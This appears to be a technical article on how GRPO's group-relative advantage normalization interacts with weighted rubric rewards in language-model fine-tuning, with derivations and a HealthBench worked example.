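# How group-relative advantage normalization interacts with rubric item weights in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

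## Weighted rubrics and scoring answers against their group

Fine-tuning adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text towards the answers its developers want. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often compute the reward by comparing a result with the known one or by running tests. Medical advice and long research reports can't be checked this way, because an answer can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but unsafe.

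Rubrics are a way around this. A rubric lists requirements for the answer to a particular prompt, and a second language model, the judge, marks each requirement as met or unmet. Each requirement is worth a number of points based on its importance. Many developers add up the points and pass the total to GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

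### From a rubric to a reward

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, print a case from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. A user takes cough syrup every morning and an energy drink every day, feels jittery, and wants to know whether to worry. Three of the requirements, with the judge's decisions on one answer, are these:

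| Item | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends checking the exact ingredients on the cough syrup label | 7 | 1 (met) |
| Advises changing caffeine intake to see whether the jitteriness improves | 9 | 1 (met) |
| Recommends a medical evaluation if symptoms such as severe anxiety or panic appear | 9 | 0 (unmet) |

Each row is a rubric item (many papers say "criterion"), the points are the item weight, and the judge's 1 or 0 is the verdict. Tyagi and colleagues query the judge separately for every item on every answer and instruct it not to let the weight affect its verdict. They also tried a single call for a whole category of items, which took fewer calls, but the judge tended to merge or skip items. With 16 answers per prompt and an average of 8.4 items per rubric, as in their image-and-text dataset, judging each item separately takes about 134 calls per prompt.

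The usual way to turn verdicts into a reward comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For an answer $y$, with weights $w_j$ and verdicts $v_j(y)$,

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, v_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

If the three items above were the whole rubric, the answer would earn (7 + 9) / 25 = 0.64. Dividing by the total weight puts rewards from long and short rubrics on the same scale. Some developers weight every item equally, as in *RubricArmor* (2026), where the reward is the fraction of items met.

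Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics from a reference answer and label each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. They set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. As an alternative to summing the weighted items explicitly, they had the judge read all the items with their labels and return one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave better results overall, though they note that the explicit sum offers more control and is easier to interpret. Only the explicit sum gives each item a definite number of points in the reward, which makes it possible to trace a weight's effect.

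### Items that cost points

Some items describe things an answer should not do. HealthBench weights items from −10 to 10 and gives these negative weights, so a verdict of 1 on such an item means the answer showed the bad behaviour and loses the points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows the official scoring, under which a single conversation can score below zero and only the average over all conversations is clipped to between 0 and 1.

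For training, researchers usually convert these items so that good behaviour earns points. Gunjal and colleagues reword them ("The response avoids misinformation") and give them positive weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the wording and reverse the verdict:

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\, v_j(y) + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,\bigl(1 - v_j(y)\bigr)}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

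Tyagi and colleagues make the same conversion on HealthBench during training and go back to the official signed scoring for evaluation.

The conversion matters little when training compares answers with each other, because the comparison depends on the gap between their scores. For an item with weight −8, HealthBench's convention gives −8 to an answer with the fault and 0 to a clean answer. After the reversal, they get 0 and 8. Before any division by total weight, the gap is eight points either way. Rewording the item can matter more, because a judge may not decide "avoids misinformation" and "contains misinformation" as exact opposites.

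### From a reward to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning papers call the model under training the policy, and the basic tool for changing it is the policy gradient. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\bigr].$$

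The gradient term is the direction in which a small parameter change raises the probability of $y$ fastest. The update makes $y$ more likely if its advantage $A(y)$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the advantage is zero, $y$ has no influence on this part of the update.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives a better advantage than using the reward alone. The baseline is an estimate of what the model normally scores on that prompt. Rubric rewards mostly lie between 0 and 1, so without a baseline, training would make nearly every sampled answer more likely, the poor ones only a little less so than the good ones. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard method, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn a value for every token (word fragment) even though the reward usually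 arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the second network and computes the baseline from the rewards of the sampled answers. For each prompt, GRPO works as follows.

1. The current model writes $G$ answers. These are the group, and many papers call each answer a "rollout". *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64; Gunjal and colleagues and Tyagi and colleagues used 16.
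2. The judge and the reward formula give each answer a reward, $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. This step is centring.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, or spread. Centring followed by this division is standardization.
5. It gives the resulting number to every token of the answer as its advantage.

In one line,

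$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i - \bar R)^2}.$$

Suppose the model writes four answers to the cough syrup question. Answer A meets all three items and earns 1.00. Answers B and C recommend checking the label and changing caffeine intake but leave out the medical evaluation, so they earn 0.64 each. Answer D recommends only checking the label and earns 0.28. The mean is 0.64 and the standard deviation is about 0.255, so the advantages are +1.41 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1.41 for D. Training makes A more likely and D less likely. B and C contribute nothing, even though they met most of the rubric by weight, because their scores equal the group mean. GRPO does not track which words satisfied which item, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and A's opening pleasantries are credited as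 much as its sentence about seeing a doctor.

If all the answers get the same score, the spread is zero and the division is undefined, so Tyagi and colleagues set every advantage to zero, and the model learns nothing from the group at that step. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore lists a requirement that any reward used with GRPO should vary whenever the answers differ in quality.

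The method also includes two safeguards. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction (20% in Tyagi and colleagues' runs) from its value when the model generated the answer. A KL penalty measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy and pulls the model back towards that copy.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, still calls its method GRPO but omits the division in step 4, defining the advantage as the reward minus the group mean. For the four answers above, this would give +0.36, 0, 0 and −0.36. The order is the same, but the nonzero advantages are smaller than they are with the division.

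### How rubrics and GRPO came together

*DeepSeekMath* was about mathematics and did not use rubrics. The combination of GRPO and rubrics dates from 2025, when Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 scientific ones. They compared rubric-based scoring with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Their best rubric method improved on that baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

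*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) also uses weighted items, but it compares answers in pairs and uses no group mean or spread. A model wrote a checklist of yes/no requirements for each of 130,000 user instructions and gave each requirement an importance from 0 to 100. A judge scored answers on every requirement from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts, with help from a small checking program where a requirement was exact enough for one. The weighted average of these scores decided which of two answers was better. The model being trained then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only a preferred and a rejected answer. The paper argues that answers too alike in quality give no useful signal, so training used only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement. Training on these pairs improved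 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks tested.

By 2026, GRPO was the algorithm most often used with rubrics in published work. Shan and Shao (2026) list 19 methods in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Eight use GRPO and a ninth extends it, while the rest use PPO, DPO or extensions of these, or train separate reward models. *SetGRPO* (2026) describes existing research on rubric-based reinforcement learning as building on GRPO. The combination is now used well beyond text-only medicine. *V-Rubrics* (2026) applies it to models that read images, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) to agents that search for sources and write reports. *Rubricon* (2026) uses GRPO to compare rubrics, training the same model on HealthBench prompts with rubrics from different generators to see which are better. In some of these systems, the rubric supplies only part of the reward. *V-Rubrics*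 gives equal weight to the rubric and a score for the answer itself, and *DEEPRUBRIC* adds smaller rewards for format, citations and use of search tools.

Most companies do not publish their training methods, so the number of papers is a poor guide to how they train their largest models. DeepSeek does publish its methods. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes using GRPO on general tasks, with a reward model that has separate rubrics for each prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO to train a set of specialist models, with rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify. The model being trained also acts as the judge, replacing conventional reward models that output only a score. At least one leading developer therefore combines GRPO with rubrics at the largest scale.

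### What the weights are for

Rubric writers use weights to set how much each item matters. Gunjal and colleagues state that factual correctness must outweigh stylistic clarity, and that weights ensure it does. This holds for the reward, where an item with weight 9 changes an answer's total three times as much as an item with weight 3. However, the model learns from the advantage, which GRPO computes by comparing that total with the totals of the other answers in the group.

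In the cough syrup group, all four answers recommended checking the label. That item added 7 points to every reward and to the mean, so it cancelled out of every advantage. An item that every answer in the group meets is called a saturated item. One that no answer meets is a uniformly failed item (some papers say "dead"), and it doesn't affect the advantages either. The two varying items, which some answers met and others did not, separated A from D. These labels describe an item within a particular group, so the same item can be uniformly failed early in training, vary for a while, and end up saturated.

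Tyagi and colleagues argue that a fixed weighted sum uses each item's weight to represent both how important the item is in a finished answer and how useful it currently is for teaching the model. These can differ. A physician who gives 9 points to a recommendation for emergency care is judging its importance for patients, and has no reason to consider how often a partly trained model already includes it.

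*Rubrics as Rewards* contains an early hint that importance labels may not improve training. Gunjal and colleagues trained with parts of the rubric removed and scored the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. Training with the full rubrics gave 37.2%, compared with 38.8% without the importance labels and 34.9% with only the Essential items. The extra items apparently helped, even though labeling their importance did not. Removing the pitfalls made no difference either. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of writing good pitfalls automatically, but that doesn't explain why the labels didn't help. The labels may have been poor, or the 1.6-point difference may be mostly noise. It is also possible that good weights would have had little effect, because the comparison within each group had already determined which items the model could learn from.

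## The algebra of an item with the same verdict on every answer

When the reward is a weighted sum, any constant item, meaning one with the same verdict on every answer, cancels as the label-checking item did in the cough syrup example. Rearranging the formula for the centred reward proves this.

### The centred reward, item by item

Write $v_{ij}$ for the verdict on item $j$ in answer $i$, $\bar v_j$ for the fraction of the group that meets item $j$, and $W$ for the total weight. Then

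$$
\begin{aligned}
R_i - \bar R &= \frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j v_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j v_{kj} \\
&= \frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j v_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j \bar v_j \\
&= \frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j\,(v_{ij} - \bar v_j).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line swaps the order of the two sums, and the third collects the terms for each item. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) calls each term the credit an answer receives for that item, and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) uses the same sum.

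If every answer meets item $j$, each $v_{ij}$ is 1 and so is $\bar v_j$, and the item's term is $w_j(1-1)=0$. If no answer meets it, the term is $w_j(0-0)=0$. The weight multiplies a zero in both cases, so it makes no difference whether the item is worth 1 point or 1,000. For the cough syrup group, the terms before division by $W = 25$ are:

| Item | Weight | Fraction meeting it | A | B and C | D |
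|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the label | 7 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change caffeine intake | 9 | 0.75 | +2.25 | +2.25 | −6.75 |
| Medical evaluation | 9 | 0.25 | +6.75 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| Sum | | | +9 | 0 | −9 |

Dividing the sums by 25 gives +0.36, 0, 0 and −0.36, as before. Unlike the zeros in the label row, the zeros for B and C result from cancellation. The judge did distinguish B and C from other answers, but the 2.25 points they gain for the caffeine advice offset the 2.25 they lose for leaving out the medical evaluation. Partial cancellation is common. In Zhu and colleagues' training runs, the overall advantage had the opposite sign to the credit for at least one item in 54.6% of medical answers and 50.4% of scientific ones.

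The weight of a constant item affects only the divisor $W$. Raising the label item from 7 points to 700 leaves the bottom row of the table unchanged, but $W$ grows from 25 to 718 and A's centred reward shrinks from 0.36 to about 0.013. Yang and colleagues prove that standardization removes any divisor the whole group shares. A method that only centres, such as the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* or Zhu and colleagues' own, keeps the shrinkage. With these methods, a heavy constant item still can't favour one answer over another, but it shrinks the centred rewards of all of them, so the prompt counts for less relative to other prompts in the same batch.

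### Why other policy-gradient methods also get zero

It would be easy to conclude that GRPO throws away something another algorithm could use. For an item whose verdict never changes under the current model, this is wrong, and the reason has nothing to do with groups. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero:

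$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) &= 1 \\
\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) &= 0 \\
\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) &= 0 \\
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr] &= 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The third line uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, calls the result the Expected Grad-Log-Prob lemma. In *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Ma instead derives the lemma from the case of a constant reward. No change of parameters can improve a constant reward, so its gradient must be zero.

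Now take an item that receives the verdict $c$ on every answer the model could give. Its contribution to the expected policy gradient, with no baseline at all, is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{w_j c}{W}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Bigr] = \frac{w_j c}{W}\cdot 0 = 0.$$

Training can't make every answer more likely at once, and a reward that every answer earns doesn't favor any of them. The expected reward is $\sum_j w_j p_j / W$, where $p_j$ is item $j$'s pass rate (the probability that an answer from the current model meets it). In the gradient of the expected reward, the weight $w_j$ therefore multiplies $\nabla p_j$, the gradient of the pass rate with respect to the model's parameters. For a constant item, $\nabla p_j$ is zero, so its weight has no effect on the gradient.

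Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so hardly any item is perfectly constant. A theorem by Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, covers the nearly constant case. For a prompt with expected reward $V$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le 6L\gamma\cdot \mathrm{SD}(R)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters, and $\mathrm{SD}(R)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over all the answers the model might give. As that deviation goes to zero, so does the gradient, even if the expected reward is terrible. Treating one item's weighted verdict as the whole reward gives the same bound for that item. The bound also holds for PPO at the start of each of its iterations, and PPO uses no groups.

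Centring matters for what happens in an actual sample. Without it, a saturated item adds

$$\frac{w_j}{W}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

to the update. This averages to zero over many groups, but it is rarely zero for any particular 16 answers. It pushes up whichever answers the model happened to write, and the next group pushes somewhere else. Ma gives an example of how bad the noise can get. Suppose the reward is 1,001 or 998 with equal probability, and the corresponding gradients of log-probability are $z$ and $-z$. The uncentred estimates are $1001z$ and $-998z$. Subtracting 1,000 from the rewards changes them to $z$ and $2z$. Both pairs average $1.5z$, but the first needs an enormous number of samples before the average becomes visible. A uniformly failed item adds no such noise, because its verdict of 0 wipes out its term even without centring.

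With centring, the term for a constant item is zero before any gradient enters, so the cancellation is exact in every group. There is a small technical price. The standard argument for baselines requires one that doesn't depend on the answer under evaluation, while the group mean includes that answer's own reward. *CoRPO* (2025) treats the group mean as a finite-sample estimate of the model's true expected reward. Working through the expectation for independent answers, with centring and no division by the spread, gives item $j$ an average contribution of

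$$\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{G}\Bigr)\frac{w_j}{W}\,\nabla_\theta p_j .$$

Subtracting the group mean shortens the expected step to 7/8 of its length for groups of eight and 15/16 for groups of sixteen, without changing its direction.

### Agreement by chance in a finite group

An item can also be constant in one group without being constant under the model. If each answer meets it independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers agree is

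$$p^G + (1-p)^G .$$

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for mathematics problems with a single right-or-wrong reward, and it applies unchanged to one rubric item. The probability is lowest at $p = 0.5$ and symmetric around it (*DRIFT*, 2026), so an item that nearly all answers meet and one that nearly all answers fail share a row.

| Pass rate | All 8 answers agree | All 16 answers agree |
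|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 (or 0.1) | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 (or 0.01) | 92.3% | 85.1% |

The last row is discouraging for rare good behaviour. Suppose one answer in a hundred recommends the medical evaluation. The model can learn this, but in 92% of groups of eight, every answer fails the item. Doubling the group size helps only a little, and even with the 64 answers used in *DeepSeekMath*, the figure is about 53%. When just one answer in a group of 16 meets the item, its advantage is large. It gains 15/16 of the item's weight, and each of the others loses 1/16.

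The formula needs the pass rate for a particular prompt. Using an average over prompts understates how often all the answers in a group get the same verdict, as Nie and colleagues prove with Jensen's inequality. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they report that Qwen3.5-9B had a mean pass rate of 0.325, which predicts agreement 56% of the time for groups of two. The measured agreement rate was 90%, because the model always failed 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%. Likewise, a rubric item with an average pass rate of one half could be met by every answer on half the prompts and by none on the rest, so its verdict would never vary within a group.

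Nie and colleagues tested an alternative to centring that gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. In an all-wrong group, this fixed reference lowers the probability of the sampled answers and shifts it to others, including correct ones. The expected gradient from such groups is proportional to $(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla p$, so centring discards some information when the agreement is accidental. With groups of four, the fixed reference reached 73.8% on GSM8K, against 28.4% for a standardized group-mean baseline and 25.5% for the untrained model. With groups of eight, the fixed reference scored 85.8% and the baseline 81.7%.

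This doesn't contradict the lemma. If $p$ can't move, $\nabla p$ is zero, so the fixed reference gains nothing on average either. It also brings back the noise from problems the model always solves. For a single right-or-wrong reward, centring doesn't change the average direction of the update. Nie and colleagues calculate that, with a pass rate of about 0.25 and groups of four, the expected gradient is 2.0 times $\nabla p$ for the fixed reference and 1.425 times for their baseline. They reject gradient size as the explanation for the results, because a third method had a smaller expected gradient than the baseline (1.016 times $\nabla p$) but still beat the baseline, with 45.9%. They instead credit learning from groups whose answers all agree, which the fixed reference and the third method do and the baseline does not. The gap is much smaller with eight answers per group, which suggests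 that accidental agreement is mainly a problem of small groups, at least on GSM8K.

Rubrics make it harder to notice when every answer in a group gets the same verdict on an item. With a single right-or-wrong reward, a tied group has advantages of exactly zero, as *BV-Blend* (2026) shows in a short formal proof, and a developer can count such groups in the training log. With a rubric, answers that get the same verdict on the most important item usually differ on some other item, so the update is based on that other item and the total reward looks normal.

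Judge errors can keep an item from canceling when every answer meets it. If the judge gets 1% of its verdicts wrong, about 15% of groups of sixteen answers will contain at least one false failure, and in those groups the item enters the comparison at its full weight. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) models judge errors as independent noise that averages out over many equally weighted items. The errors average out less when one item is much heavier than the rest.

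### Mastered items and items out of reach

Saturated and uniformly failed items have the same term in the algebra because the update depends only on differences between answers, and neither item produces any. But training could still gain all the points on a uniformly failed item, whereas a saturated item already earns full points on that prompt.

The model has to produce a passing answer before reinforcement learning can favour it. Razin and colleagues compared ways of getting it to do so on GRUE, a set of text-generation tasks, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had poor rewards with almost no variation, and reinforcement learning barely improved those rewards. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding more varied output did not solve the problem. Supervised training on example answers worked better, since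 it raises the probability of a given text without a worse one for comparison. On some datasets, supervised training on examples for only 1% of the prompts was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

Whether there is "nothing left to teach" also depends on the rubric. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, point out that equal scores can come from answers that are nearly alike or from a rubric too coarse to separate different ones. They distinguish the two cases by measuring how varied the texts are. Their judge gives each answer one overall score, so the item-by-item sum doesn't apply to their method, but single items have the same ambiguity. For example, four quite different answers may all meet "gives clear advice", but a stricter item might separate them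 in a way that is useful for training.

### Changes the algebra does not rule out

The cancellation applies only within one group of answers to one prompt. Yang and colleagues observe that generic items such as "uses clear language" recur across many prompts in rubric datasets. Such an item can be saturated on a medical question but vary across answers to a legal one, and training on the legal question changes parameters the model uses for both.

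Updates to those shared parameters can also make the model lose what it has mastered. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, retested a model on image-and-text reasoning problems it had earlier solved in every sampled attempt. In 269 of 1,275 retests (21%), the new attempts included both right and wrong answers, so the problem could again produce a training signal. Similarly, after standard rubric training in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model failed 10.8% of the medical rubric items and 9.5% of the scientific rubric items that it had met before training. Some of those items had probably never been saturated, so these figures don't measure the loss of saturated items alone.

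Part of the drift may come from how GRPO assigns credit. Answer D in the cough syrup group has a negative advantage, which GRPO applies to all its tokens, including those in the sentence that correctly recommends checking the label. Answer A's positive advantage reinforces a similar sentence, but the two effects may not cancel out.

The KL penalty acts outside the advantage. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) bounds the size of the GRPO gradient from above with two terms, one proportional to the sum of the absolute advantages and the other to the gradient of the KL penalty. When all the advantages are zero, the second term remains. If the model learned to recommend checking the label during training and the reference copy seldom does, the penalty pulls the model back towards leaving the advice out. A saturated item does not counteract this pull until some answer omits the advice and the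 item's verdict varies again.

### Rewards that are not plain sums

The proof also requires every answer's score to have the same divisor. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, the scoring program divides by the total weight of the items that apply to each attempt. If two attempts both meet a 7-point item, but the applicable items total 25 points for the first and 16 for the second, the item adds 0.28 to the first score and 0.44 to the second. Its contribution then no longer cancels when the group mean is subtracted.

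Gates disrupt the weighted sum more severely. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the sum by zero if an answer fails any essential item, so that extra detail can't make up for a critical failure. *Bank-World* has a similar rule for mandatory items. Suppose the cough syrup rubric gained an essential item that none of the four answers met. In a plain sum, A would keep its lead over D. With the gate, all four would score zero, and the group would provide no training signal, even from the two items that vary. If all four answers met the essential item, the gate would multiply every reward by one and change nothing.

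An item with the same verdict on every answer can still matter if the reward multiplies verdicts together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a reward that sorts items into blocks and gives credit for a block only if an answer meets every item in it. If the answers meet each item independently, the expected reward rises with one item's pass rate at a rate equal to the block's share of the total weight times the probability of meeting the rest of the block. For example, if the caffeine and medical evaluation items form one 18-point block and no answer recommends the evaluation, the caffeine advice earns nothing, however much the answers differ on it. If every answer recommends the evaluation, the caffeine advice earns all 18 points, twice its own weight.

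The same work tests this change in incentives without any training, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Edits that named something relevant without analysing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points. When the same items, word for word, counted only in blocks, these edits lowered the reward by 0.3 points, less than the roughly one-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

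Some developers keep negative weights during training and clip the total at zero, which can also hide differences between answers. Suppose two answers earn 3 and 7 points out of 25 and both contain a fault worth −8. Their totals are −5 and −1, so both are clipped to zero, and the shared fault erases the 4-point difference between them. Reversing the verdict on the fault, as Mahmoud and colleagues do, avoids this because no total can then fall below zero.

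Centring removes a real signal, even in very large groups, when the whole group shares a reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) considers such rewards, for example a point for every answer if at least one of them is correct. The model could earn more of this reward by changing its behaviour, since it varies between groups, but GRPO subtracts all of it because it is the same within each group. Ordinary rubric items avoid this because the judge marks each answer separately. An item about the group as a whole, such as "at least one answer considers a drug interaction", would cancel every time.

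## The algebra of dividing by the group's spread

Standardization divides every centred reward in a group by the same spread $s$, so it can't change the order of the answers or the balance between items. It does change how strongly the model learns from one group compared with another. The spread comes from the items whose scores vary within the group, and an item's contribution to the spread is a better measure of its influence than its weight.

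### Splitting the variance among the items

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, apply this identity to GRPO's divisor when the reward has several components. For a rubric, it becomes

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{W^2}\Bigl[\sum_j w_j^2\,\bar v_j(1-\bar v_j) + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k \operatorname{Cov}(v_j,v_k)\Bigr].$$

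The factor $\bar v_j(1-\bar v_j)$ is the variance of a yes/no verdict. It peaks at 0.25, when half the group meets the item, and is zero when all the verdicts agree. The covariance of two items is the fraction of answers that meet both, minus the product of the fractions that meet each one. It is positive if the same answers tend to meet both items, and negative if answers that meet one tend to miss the other.

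An item's variance share is its own variance term plus its covariances with the other items, as a fraction of the total:

$$S_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_j v_j/W,\;R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)} = \frac{w_j^2\,\bar v_j(1-\bar v_j)+\sum_{k\neq j} w_j w_k \operatorname{Cov}(v_j,v_k)}{W^2 s^2}.$$

The shares add up to 1. They also describe the advantages, because the mean squared advantage in any group with some spread is exactly 1, and $S_j$ is item $j$'s part of it:

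$$S_j = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{w_j(v_{ij}-\bar v_j)}{W s}\,A_i .$$

In the cough syrup group, the caffeine and medical evaluation items each have a variance of 0.1875. Their covariance is 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.0625, since only answer A meets both. Each of these two items accounts for 81 × (0.1875 + 0.0625) = 20.25 of the total variance of 40.5 squared points, or 50%. The label item contributes none of the variance, although it has 28% of the weight.

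Researchers in educational measurement worked on this problem decades ago. In *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, Shear and Nath (2024) call assigned weights "nominal weights" and calculate "effective weights" with the formula above, which they trace to a 1970 paper by Wang and Stanley. Their example is Colorado's school ratings, which give test achievement a weight of 40 and student growth 60. Across 1,651 elementary and middle school units, achievement scores had a standard deviation of 22.4 percentage points and growth scores 16.2, with a correlation of 0.52. The effective weights were therefore about 47% for achievement and 53% for growth. The state deliberately gave growth the larger weight, but most of the intended difference disappeared because schools differ more in achievement.

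For uncorrelated yes/no items, the covariances drop out and each item's share of the variance is proportional to $w_j^2\,\bar v_j(1-\bar v_j)$, or $w_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$ in a very large group. Because the weight is squared, effective weights differ from unequal nominal weights even when all the components have the same variance, as Shear and Nath point out. Among items that vary equally, the variance share exaggerates the differences between the weights the rubric author set. For example, two uncorrelated items worth 9 and 3 points, each met by half the group, have 75% and 25% of the weight but 90% and 10% of the variance.

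Influence can be defined in other ways. According to *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014), a component's unique contribution to the variance is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the correlation between a reward component and the advantage. Suppose every answer meets either both a 1-point item and a 9-point item or neither, and nothing else in the rubric varies. Both items correlate perfectly with the advantage, but their variance shares are 10% and 90%. Training favours answers that meet both items, so the correlation is the better guide to what the model will learn, but the variance share better identifies which points caused the learning. Shear and Nath prefer the variance share partly because a simple correlation can overstate a component's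 influence.

### Standardization ignores the scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward in a group by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ leaves the advantages unchanged:

$$\frac{(aR_i+b)-(a\bar R+b)}{a\,s}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}=A_i .$$

Doubling all the weights therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. Yang and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 of their paper that a shared divisor cancels. The paper concerns a training method that ignores a random subset of the rubric at each step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining items, so the advantages are the same whether the reward is divided by the weight of those items, by the average of that weight, or not at all. The proposition requires some spread in the group's rewards and covers only a factor that applies to the whole reward. Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling a single component can reorder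 the answers.

The most important consequence concerns a group in which only one item varies. If $k$ of the $G$ answers meet it, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{met}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{unmet}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}} .$$

When a group's answers differ on only one rubric item, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that item's weight. If one answer in four meets the item, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the item is worth 1 point or 10. A group whose answers differ only in tone therefore gets advantages as large as a group with the same split whose answers differ only in whether they send the patient to hospital.

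*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a variant without the division, called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). The paper was about questions with right-or-wrong rewards, and it objected that the divisor gives some questions more weight than others according to their difficulty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the effect exactly. Write $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ for the average gradients of log-probability among the answers that meet and fail the single varying item, and $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for the spread of its verdicts. Adding the item's weight to their derivation gives these updates:

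$$\text{GRPO: } \;\sigma\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-),\qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \;\frac{w_j}{W}\,\sigma^2\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-).$$

Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the update is proportional to the points at stake, and it depends on the verdicts through $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33 for a 7–1 split and 0.50 for an even one, so the coefficient of GRPO's update is about a third smaller for the 7–1 split. Under Dr. GRPO, it is 56% smaller (0.109 against 0.25). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the division as making nearly unanimous groups "louder", which is true compared with Dr. GRPO. However, GRPO's coefficient for the whole group is still largest when the verdicts split evenly, even though the lone dissenting answer in a 7–1 split gets an advantage of magnitude 2.65. The guide's further claim that GRPO puts the most emphasis on nearly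 unanimous groups is therefore misleading.

Bay and Yearick use the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate the size of the shift. Very easy and very hard problems contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without standardization and 24.7% with it. For rubrics, this shift occurs in addition to the loss of the weights.

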